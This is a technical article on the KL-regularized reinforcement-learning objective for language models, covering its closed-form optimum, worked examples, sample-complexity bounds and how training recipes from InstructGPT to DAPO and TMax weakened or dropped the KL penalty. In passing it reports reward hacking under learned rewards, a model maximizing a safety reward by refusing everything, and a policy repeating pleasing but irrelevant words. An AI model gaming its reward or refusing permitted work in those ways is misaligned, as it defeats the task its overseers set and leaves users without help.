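# The KL-Regularized Objective in Learning Theory and Its Weakening or Removal in Language-Model Training

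## The KL-regularized objective and its solution

The KL-regularized objective defines what a language model should become under reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjust a system according to scores on its own attempts. It is the average score of the model's responses minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Learning theorists who study this kind of training usually take the penalized score as the quantity to maximize. In practice, however, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL penalties have become less common as the field has turned to reasoning models, and that many code bases for such models switch them off. How much this matters depends on which policies have the highest penalized score, which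 a short derivation can show.

### Policy, reference and reward

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. The model therefore defines, for any prompt x, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses the theory's usual idealization, in which prompts arrive at random and the learner chooses whole responses to them and receives a number for each response it submits.

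That number is the reward, r(x, y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second neural network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline. Engineers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from this model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))). Finally, they train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning against the reward model.

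In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For example, it may compare a final answer in mathematics with the known solution or run the tests for a piece of code. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that the same objective covers both learned and programmed rewards.

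The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of a model, usually the fine-tuned checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts.

### The formula

The objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E averages over prompts and over responses sampled from π, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single prompt the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

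with natural logarithms, and the objective averages this over prompts too. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Below, *regularized value* means J_β(π), and *plain reward* means E[r(x, y)] alone, which is what remains of the formula at β = 0.

The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's own responses. It is large when π often produces responses that π_ref almost never produces, and fairly insensitive to responses that π has stopped producing. Suppose a policy always gives one answer, to which the reference assigns probability 0.09. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.09), about 2.4. Swapping the order would make the divergence infinite, because the reference sometimes gives answers that the policy never gives. The reverse KL is also convenient in practice because, as Lambert explains,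 it can be estimated by sampling from the model in training and comparing the log-probabilities under the two models, though the choice of estimator also has consequences.

Papers in learning theory often replace β with its inverse. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) write the penalty as η⁻¹ KL(π‖π_ref), so η = 1/β. A large η means a weak penalty, and a bound that grows with η gets worse as the penalty weakens.

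### The best policy in closed form

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y), which must sum to one, so as to maximize

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the textbook derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

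r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

So the optimal policy is the reference with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, and then rescaled. Two responses with equal reward keep the ratio they had under the reference. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels against Z. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward; Ji and colleagues note that any policy that gives such a response positive probability has a regularized value of minus infinity. As long as β is positive,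 the optimal policy is randomized, and even the worst response keeps some probability if the reference gave it any.

For a real model, Z(x) sums over too many possible responses to compute, so nobody computes π* directly. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) solves the closed form for the reward, which gives β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. Engineers can then train the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop.

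### Regularized value as a distance

The closed form leads to an identity on which much of the theory rests. Taking logarithms gives log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substitute this into the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π*:

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ]

= KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r(y)]/β + log Z.

Multiply by β and the first two terms become −J_β(π), which leaves β KL(π‖π*) = β log Z − J_β(π). The left side is zero when π = π*, so β log Z is the highest attainable value, J_β(π*). Hence

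J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in nearly this form. The identity is exact for every policy that puts no probability on responses that have zero probability under the reference. It also completes the previous subsection's argument, since the Lagrange condition showed only that π* is a stationary point. Because the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, π* is the unique maximizer.

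The objective scores a policy by its distance from one particular randomized policy, π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reading the objective this way, more as matching a target distribution than as pursuing reward under a penalty. This reading makes it easier to see than the original formula does that a policy with more reward than π* still has a lower regularized value than π*, just as a policy with less reward does.

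The left side of the identity is the *regularized regret* of π. Foster and colleagues bound it for the policy that a learning algorithm outputs, Zhao and colleagues call the same quantity suboptimality, and Ji and colleagues sum it over all rounds of interaction. A bound on regularized regret therefore limits how far a policy can be from π*, but drawing a conclusion about plain reward takes a further step.

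Treating a response as a single choice gives the same result as treating it token by token. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the identity for multi-step decisions, where the shortfall in value equals the expected discounted sum, over the states that π visits, of β times the divergence between π and π* at each state. For a language model, the states are partial responses. Without discounting, the divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence for the whole response.

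### A prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of which A is wrong and B and C are correct. The reference gives A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09, and C with probability 0.01. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B or C.

At β = 1, the closed form multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e, about 2.718. The weights are then 0.900, 0.245 and 0.027, which sum to 1.172, so the optimal policy answers correctly with probability 0.272/1.172, or about 23%. B has a probability of 20.9% and C has 2.3%. At the weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,026, and the optimal policy answers correctly 99.96% of the time. B then has a probability of just under 90% and C just under 10%. The ratio of B to C is 9 to 1 at every positive β.

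The table compares the regularized values of four fixed policies with the best attainable value.

| Policy | Plain reward (β = 0) | KL from reference | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Always B | 1 | 2.4079 | −1.4079 | 0.7592 |
| Always C | 1 | 4.6052 | −3.6052 | 0.5395 |
| B and C at 9 to 1, never A | 1 | 2.3026 | −1.3026 | 0.7697 |
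| Best attainable | 1 | – | 0.1586 | 0.7698 |

At β = 1, every policy that is always right has a lower value than the untrained reference, and the optimal policy is wrong 77% of the time. That penalty is very strong for a reward that runs from 0 to 1, but the algebra allows it. At β = 0.1, the always-right policies have higher values than the reference, but they still differ from one another. "Always C" falls short of the optimum by 0.2303, more than twenty times the shortfall of "always B". A grader would give both the same score, and their values differ only because the reference produced C less often than B. The identity gives the same shortfall for "always C", since π* assigns C a probability of 0.09996 and 0.1 × log(1/0.09996) is 0.2303.

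With 0/1 rewards there is a simple general formula. If the reference is correct with probability p, the optimal policy is correct with probability

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

Dymetman uses this relation to show that the effect of a given β depends on how often the reference is right. For the optimum to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, β must be infinite, which leaves the reference unchanged. The effect of β also differs between prompts, and a training run normally applies one β to easy and hard prompts together. At β = 0.1, the optimum solves a prompt about 69% of the time if the reference solves it once in ten thousand attempts, but only about 2% of the time if the reference solves it once in a million.

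### A vanishing penalty and no penalty

As β shrinks towards zero in the example, the probability of A goes to zero, and those of B and C approach 0.9 and 0.1. Dymetman proves that, for 0/1 rewards in general, the optimal policy converges as β → 0 to the reference conditioned on being correct, which he calls the filtered model. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all policies that are always correct.

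When β = 0, the objective is plain reward, and "always B", "always C" and every mixture of the two have a value of exactly 1. The objective therefore has infinitely many maximizers and does not distinguish among them. The limit β → 0 selects one of these maximizers, but at β = 0 where training ends up depends on the starting point, the update rule and chance.

At any positive β, the filtered model scores higher on the objective than every other policy that is always correct, but its lead shrinks in proportion to β. In the example, the lead is 2.30β over "always C" and 0.105β over "always B". At β = 0.001, the lead over "always B" is about one ten-thousandth of a unit of reward, which noise in gradient estimates from a modest number of samples could easily swamp. The theorem's limit also concerns all probability distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Dymetman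 argues that when the network cannot represent the filtered model, lowering β tends to drive training towards a handful of correct responses instead.

The limit as β → 0 and the case β = 0 differ only when several responses share the highest reward. A learned reward model outputs real numbers, and if one response scores strictly higher than all others, the policy that always gives that response is the only maximizer of plain reward and is also the limit. In RLVR, ties are normal because most problems have many correct solutions.

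### PPO, GRPO and two kinds of restraint

The objective leaves open how to adjust a network's weights. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, alternates between sampling a batch of responses and taking one or more gradient steps on it. Write π_old for the policy that generated the batch and π_θ for the policy with the current weights. For each token t, let ρ_t be the token's probability under π_θ divided by its probability under π_old, and let A_t be its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the average alternative. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

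min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where clip cuts ρ_t off at the ends of the stated interval and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once the probability of a good token has risen by more than the factor 1 + ε, the expression goes flat and the token contributes no further gradient in that batch. The same holds for a bad token whose probability has dropped below 1 − ε times its old value. The reference policy appears nowhere in this expression. In RLHF it traditionally enters through the reward: before computing advantages, engineers subtract β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward at each token.

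Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipped ratio and simplifies the advantage. It samples G responses to the same prompt and sets

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one response in a group of ten is correct, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the correct response has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one an advantage of −1/3. In its original form GRPO then maximizes the average over the group of

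min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

with the KL term in the loss itself and outside the reward.

Both algorithms therefore restrain the policy in two ways, which discussions of "staying close to the old policy" often conflate. Clipping compares π_θ with π_old, which is updated with every new batch, while the KL penalty compares π_θ with π_ref, which is normally fixed. If ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.10 can rise to 0.12 within one batch before its gradient vanishes. The next batch starts from 0.12, so after ten batches the probability can reach 0.62 without leaving the clipping range in any batch. Over those ten batches, the token's log-ratio to the reference rises from 0 to 1.8, and the KL penalty grows with it.

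Lambert calls the combination of clipping and the KL penalty double regularization, and adds that clipping often has no effect in language-model training. If engineers take only one gradient step per batch, π_θ and π_old are identical when they compute the gradient, so every ratio equals 1 and there is nothing to clip. The number of steps varies in practice. DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. Tülu 3, an open family of language models, used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. Whatever the number of steps or the clipping range, deleting the KL term from GRPO removes the starting model, π_ref, from the objective, so engineers no longer need to keep a frozen copy of it in memory.

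## How training recipes have set, scheduled and dropped the KL term

When DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, it gave the KL term a weight of 0.04. It used a weight of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Two months later, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, which has no KL term, and several later recipes follow DAPO in omitting it.

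Nearly all the evidence on KL settings comes from open recipes. OpenAI published KL settings for models it trained in 2019 and 2022. But Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained in *DAPO* that OpenAI concealed key training details in its blog post on o1, an early reasoning model, as did DeepSeek in its report on R1. Open recipes cannot show how often closed laboratories use a KL penalty today.

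### From a target distance to a fixed weight

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They trained their reward model on human choices among four outputs. They took the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and used it for three purposes. It served as an entropy bonus, which keeps a policy from becoming too deterministic, and it kept the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

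Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose the distance in advance and let β move. At each step they computed

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and then multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). If the measured KL is 12, the relative error is 0.5, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. About 35 such steps in a row double it. With a fixed β, engineers set the price of distance and training determines how far the policy goes. With the controller they set the distance, and the price adjusts until the policy stays there.

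In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert traces the controller to the original PPO paper, which had a variant that doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. He notes that the maintainers of TRL, a widely used training library, deleted their controller in a later rewrite, and that practice has returned to a small constant or to no KL term. Some researchers still vary the penalty, but more finely. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set a separate β for each preference pair and report better results on chatbot benchmarks than earlier methods of relaxing the penalty. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), despite its title, keeps the penalty and varies it by token. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of the pretrained model's certainty at that token, so the penalty loosens where the pretrained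 model is unsure. In experiments on adding long numbers, this penalty outperformed the standard one.

By 2022 OpenAI was using a constant KL coefficient and tuning its value. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, plots human ratings against the coefficient. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The team found that the coefficient needed tuning even when they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to guard against lost abilities. The poor result at 0 is the clearest early evidence that a model trained against a learned reward does worse with no KL penalty.

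*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes the KL penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of a reward model. It puts the term in the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with 64 responses per question, a learned reward model and β = 0.04. The paper also describes an iterative version of GRPO, which retrains the reward model on fresh samples from the policy and a tenth of the data from earlier rounds. This version resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round instead of keeping it frozen at the starting model.

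These coefficients are only roughly comparable because the recipes scale their rewards differently, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to a variance of 1 under the starting model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the scale varies by prompt. With a 0/1 reward, a coefficient of 0.04 in GRPO is equivalent to 0.012 with the raw reward when one response in ten is correct, and to 0.02 when half are.

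### DeepSeek-R1's weak penalty and moving reference

DeepSeek's engineers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with programmed rewards for correct answers and correct format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. The first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself used the same KL coefficient and replacement interval.

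Each batch of 8,192 responses was used for 16 gradient steps, so the old policy in the clipped ratio changed every 16 steps, and the reference policy in the KL term changed every 25 batches. Clipping was also loose, at least in R1's first stage, where the engineers set ε to 10 instead of the more common 0.2. This lets the probability of a good token rise elevenfold within a batch before its gradient becomes zero. For a bad token, the lower limit on the ratio is negative, and the ratio is always positive, so clipping never applies. The engineers explain that a low ε cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε risked making training unstable.

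They move the reference for a similar reason. Over thousands of steps, they write, the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference, and periodic updates balance exploration against training stability. They also prefer GRPO's placement of the penalty to PPO's, because PPO's penalty on every token's reward adds up over the response and may discourage the long answers they wanted.

In the closed-form solution with 0/1 rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.04 this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the optimal policy is almost always right even on a prompt that the reference solves once in a million attempts. At β = 0.001 the factor is about 10⁴³⁴, so R1's penalty puts practically no limit on the optimal policy's success rate. Resetting the reference weakens the penalty further, because n rounds that each reach their optimum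 produce the same policy as a single round with β/n. If a coefficient of 0.001 matters, it must affect the path that training takes or the choice among correct answers.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports PPO runs on 150-million-parameter models in which a KL coefficient of 0 performed much like the default of 0.001, while a high coefficient changed which answer format the models converged to. Lowering the coefficient from 0.001 to 0 may therefore matter less than lowering it from 0.04 to 0.001.

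DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety in a second stage of R1's training, which ran for 1,700 steps. The engineers limited these rewards to the last 400 steps because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward.

### DAPO's case for removal

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They justify dropping the KL term in one short paragraph. RLHF, they write, aims to align a model's behavior without moving it too far from the initial model. When a model learns to produce long chains of reasoning, however, its distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

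Long training carries the policy far from its reference, but that alone does not justify removing the KL penalty, because the movement could be useful, harmless or damaging. The argument also needs the premises that good reasoning lies far from the starting model and that a penalty would keep the policy from reaching it. Both may well be true, but the paragraph does not argue for them. DeepSeek's engineers had started from the same observation and responded by updating the reference.

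The experiments do not fill the gap. The team measured progress on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 passes through the set. Its results table begins with "naive GRPO" at 30% and adds five changes in turn:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Naive GRPO | 30 |
| Leave truncated responses out of the loss | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
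| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight in the loss | 42 |
| Skip prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The rise from 30% to 50% does not measure what removing the KL term contributed, because no row in the table changes only that term. It is also unclear whether the baseline had the penalty. Yu and colleagues include it in their formula for GRPO but state no β for the baseline run. If the baseline had the penalty, one of the five steps also removed it; otherwise, none of the runs in the table had it.

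It is also uncertain how much each change in the table contributed. On the project's page in the documentation of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, two of the DAPO authors say that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the first of the five changes. verl's *Recipe* (2025) also lists reproduction runs. The full recipe reached 52%, compared with 50% without the rule for skipping prompts and 44% without either that rule or the equal weighting of tokens. By these figures, skipping prompts is worth 2 points, compared with 8 in the paper's table, and equal token weighting is worth 6, compared with 1 in the table. The weakest of the three runs used different hardware and software, which may account for part of this. Even so, the estimated effect of a change differs by five or six points between two sets of runs from one project, so a single row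 for the KL term would have been weak evidence too.

### Recipes that followed, and recipes that kept the term

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists several that omit the KL term and still perform well, among them DAPO, SRPO, Xiaomi's MiMo and Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO that removes two of its normalizing divisions. Two other projects dropped the term after testing it. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers, who used PPO, found that KL regularization was not essential and that it significantly held back the growth of response length, the effect that DeepSeek's engineers had suspected in PPO. Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on R1's outputs. The measured KL quickly fell towards zero, meaning that the policy stayed close to the reference, and the score on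 AIME 2024 levelled off.

The Skywork result qualifies the calculation from the closed form. A penalty that barely changes the optimum may still keep a policy near its starting point throughout any training run of practical length.

Zhang and colleagues name two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the KL loss and reported substantial improvements. Light-R1's 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, against 69.7 for the DeepSeek model it was trained from, though some of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. These results show that the KL term does not prevent progress, but neither they nor the successes without it show whether the term helps or hurts.

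Printed formulas are a poor guide to what a team ran. The survey's formula for Dr. GRPO includes the KL term, but a few pages later the survey lists Dr. GRPO among the methods that omit it. Authors reuse GRPO's objective as standard notation and can copy the KL penalty along with it.

Some recipes also drop the KL term by copying earlier ones. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent recipe for outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, lists "removing KL divergence" among the features it takes from DAPO and adds no argument of its own. DAPO's reward comes from a fixed rule, while UloRL uses a second language model to judge whether an answer matches the known solution, and this difference could matter because such a judge can make mistakes of its own. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the term "for simplicity and memory saving". *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical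 reasoning with tools, mentions the omission in a single clause. Counting recipes without a KL term therefore overstates how many teams have independently found it unnecessary.

Choosing an algorithm in training software can also determine whether the KL penalty is used. The training guide from verl (2025) turns the KL loss on for GRPO and off for DAPO. When the loss is on, the guide suggests starting with a coefficient around 0.001 and warns that larger values curb reward hacking but reduce exploration. Another code base, open-instruct, has a constant of 0.05, according to Lambert, which is fifty times verl's suggestion. Yet Lambert's example of a healthy training curve is an open-instruct run with β set to 0. The engineers still logged the KL from the reference, although it had no influence on the gradient, and it rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Lambert adds that practitioners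 watch this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Agent training in 2026

The newest recipes are for training agents, models that work through many turns of tool use before the result is scored. Lambert's lecture reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from these recipes too. The team behind GLM-5, an open Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

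TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets β = 0. Lambert, one of its authors, explains that the team tried a small KL penalty, which made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. Instability was absent in episodes with fewer than five model turns and grew once they passed ten. The team attributes it mainly to drift between the policy that generates the responses and the policy being trained. The two differ because weights are updated while long episodes are still running and because the policies run on different software. A penalty on distance from the starting model does not directly address that mismatch, and newer methods limit the drift itself.

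The KL term still appears in some 2026 papers. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model to play Go, includes the KL penalty in its stated GRPO objective. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for Indian entrance examinations on two H100 processors. They removed the term because the policy and a reference model did not fit in memory together.

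### The stated reasons

The table lists the main recipes and the reasons their developers give. The entries for Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and Logic-RL are based on Zhang and colleagues, and those for GLM-5 and TMax are based on Lambert.

| Recipe | KL term | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Constant β, or β adjusted to a target KL | Entropy, a valid reward model, coherent text |
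| InstructGPT, 2022 | Best at about 0.01–0.02 | Human ratings |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | 0.04 | Over-optimization of the reward model |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | Exploration balanced against stability |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | None | The policy can move far from its start |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2025 | None | The penalty held back response length |
| Skywork-OR1, 2025 | None | The policy stayed near the reference and scores levelled off |
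| Light-R1 and Logic-RL, 2025 | Kept | – |
| *UloRL*, 2025 | None | Follows DAPO |
| *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, 2025 | None | Simplicity and memory |
| *Aryabhata 2*, 2026 | None | Memory |
| GLM-5, 2026 | None | Faster improvement |
| TMax, 2026 | None | A small penalty lowered the reward |

The most common reason for dropping the KL term is that a reasoning model has to move far from the reference and the penalty slows it down. Skywork-OR1, Open-Reasoner-Zero and TMax support this better than DAPO does, because their developers tried the penalty and saw worse results. But those results are mostly about reward, benchmark scores or response length. The penalty trades reward for closeness to the reference, so it will tend to look bad on a measure of reward even if it protects something else. TMax's developers also measured the severity of collapse, and found that the penalty reduced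 it. The need to move far from the reference also supports a smaller β or a moving reference about as well as it supports removing the term, and DeepSeek's engineers chose both of those alternatives for R1.

Lambert makes a different argument, that the KL penalty matters less with verifiable rewards because they are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. DAPO's contrast between RLHF and reasoning is consistent with this, though Yu and colleagues do not attribute the penalty's removal to their rule-based reward. How well answer-checking programs resist exploitation is a separate question, but even a perfect checker would serve only one of the purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty. It would not preserve entropy, for instance. Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly in their first PPO and GRPO runs and raised the upper clipping limit to counter this.

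The simplest reason to drop the KL term is to save memory. Lambert notes in his textbook that GRPO already does without PPO's value model, which leaves the reference model as the one extra copy. At 16 bits per parameter, that copy takes about 40 gigabytes for a 20-billion-parameter model. This is a good reason for a small team to omit the term, but it has no bearing on whether the penalized objective is better, and it no longer applies on a machine with enough memory. It may not have been decisive for Aryabhata 2, either. Rastogi and colleagues trained small adapter matrices, 0.15% of all parameters, on top of frozen weights. In principle, switching the adapters off recovers the starting model, so computing the reference probabilities would have required an extra pass through the network but no second copy of it.

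## The case for the regularized objective as the target of learning theory

Early theoretical work on RLHF took plain reward as the goal, so the best policy was typically deterministic and always gave the top-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that this is the wrong goal for a language model, which also has to produce varied and faithful text. One of their examples is a reward for safety, which a model can maximize by refusing to answer anything. If the reward model has errors, a policy that only maximizes reward may also learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. They proposed that theory should instead study J_β, which engineers already stated as their objective and whose optimum is randomized, like the language models people use.

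Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) also appeal to practice in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They write that "nearly all RLHF practice" for aligning language models uses this objective, and that such training is remarkably efficient, since models as large as DeepSeek-R1 improve substantially within tens of thousands of samples or thousands of steps.

The paper's appeal to practice was stronger in February 2025, when the paper was first posted, than a month later, when DAPO appeared. The paper also analyzes numerical rewards instead of preferences because recipes for reasoning models use such rewards, but many of those recipes have since dropped the KL term. R1's efficiency is also weak evidence for the penalty, because R1's penalty was tiny and DAPO succeeded without one.

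The mathematical case for the regularized objective holds whether or not engineers keep the KL penalty in training. The objective has a unique optimum, so theorists can prove results about how far a learner is from it. The penalty also gives the objective a curvature that plain reward lacks, which reduces the number of samples a learner needs.

### From 1/ε² samples to η/ε

In the theorems, the learner does not know the reward function r but has a list of N candidates, one of which is correct. It uses least squares to pick the candidate r̂ that best fits the noisy rewards it has seen, then outputs π̂, the optimal policy for r̂. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples n the learner needs for the regularized value of π̂ to be within ε of the best attainable.

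Learning to maximize reward alone takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case. A learner needs about 1/ε² noisy observations to distinguish two responses whose average rewards differ by ε, and it loses ε if it picks the wrong one. Xiong and colleagues added the KL penalty to the objective, but their analysis gave the same rate. Zhao and colleagues put the sample requirement of their online algorithm at about d²/ε² when the reward is a linear function of d features.

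The reason lies in one step of the proof. Fix a prompt and write Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the error in the estimated reward. Since π̂ maximizes the objective computed with r̂,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ].

The older analysis bounds the two averages on the right separately. After n samples, a typical error is about 1/√n, so the regret is at most of that order, and reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² samples.

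But the two averages nearly cancel. Their difference is the sum over responses of (π̂(y) − π*(y)) Δ(y), and the two policies differ only because of Δ, so both factors are small. To see how small, let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + sΔ, which turns π* into π̂ as s goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the closed form gives

d/ds E_{π_s}[Δ] = η Var_{π_s}(Δ),

where η = 1/β. By the mean value theorem, the right side of the inequality equals η times the variance of Δ under some policy π_mid on the path between π* and π̂. A variance is never larger than the mean square, so

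J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ η E_{π_mid}[Δ²].

Zhao and colleagues proved this bound in *Sharp Analysis* (2024) with a somewhat longer argument, using a Taylor expansion of the exact gap, and the later fast-rate proofs for reverse KL use it or a similar bound. With this bound, errors of size 1/√n produce a gap of about η/n, so about η/ε samples are enough to reduce the gap to ε. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this means 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, leaving out factors common to both rates.

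The prompt with three answers shows that regularized regret scales with the square of the estimation error. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives answer B, whose true reward is 1, with probability 20.9%. If the learner estimates B's reward as 0.9 and gets the other two right, it gives B with probability 19.3%, and its regularized regret is 0.00079. Halving the error, to an estimate of 0.95, reduces the regret to 0.00020, about a quarter as much. By contrast, when a learner maximizes plain reward and two responses have nearly equal rewards, a tiny error can move all the probability from one to the other, so the difference between the policies does not shrink along with Δ.

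The bound still requires Δ to be small on responses from π_mid, but the learner never sampled from π_mid and does not know which policy it is.

The 2024 algorithm deals with this in two stages. First it draws about η²D² responses from the reference, where D² measures coverage. D² is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their squared disagreement on any single response to their average squared disagreement on the reference's responses. With this many samples, the estimated reward is within β of the true reward on every response, so the policy fitted to it gives every response at least a fixed fraction of the probability that π_mid gives it. The algorithm then draws about η/ε responses from this fitted policy and estimates the reward again from all the data. Coverage affects the number of samples only in the first stage, so the η²D² term is added to η/ε instead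 of multiplying it. If the feedback consists of comparisons between responses instead of rewards, the same result holds with an extra factor of e^B in both stages, where B is the largest possible reward.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that, for ε below 1/256 and η above 4, every algorithm needs on the order of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N samples on some problem. This lower bound matches what their algorithm achieves when ε is small enough, so no algorithm can improve on η/ε in general.

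### Logarithmic regret

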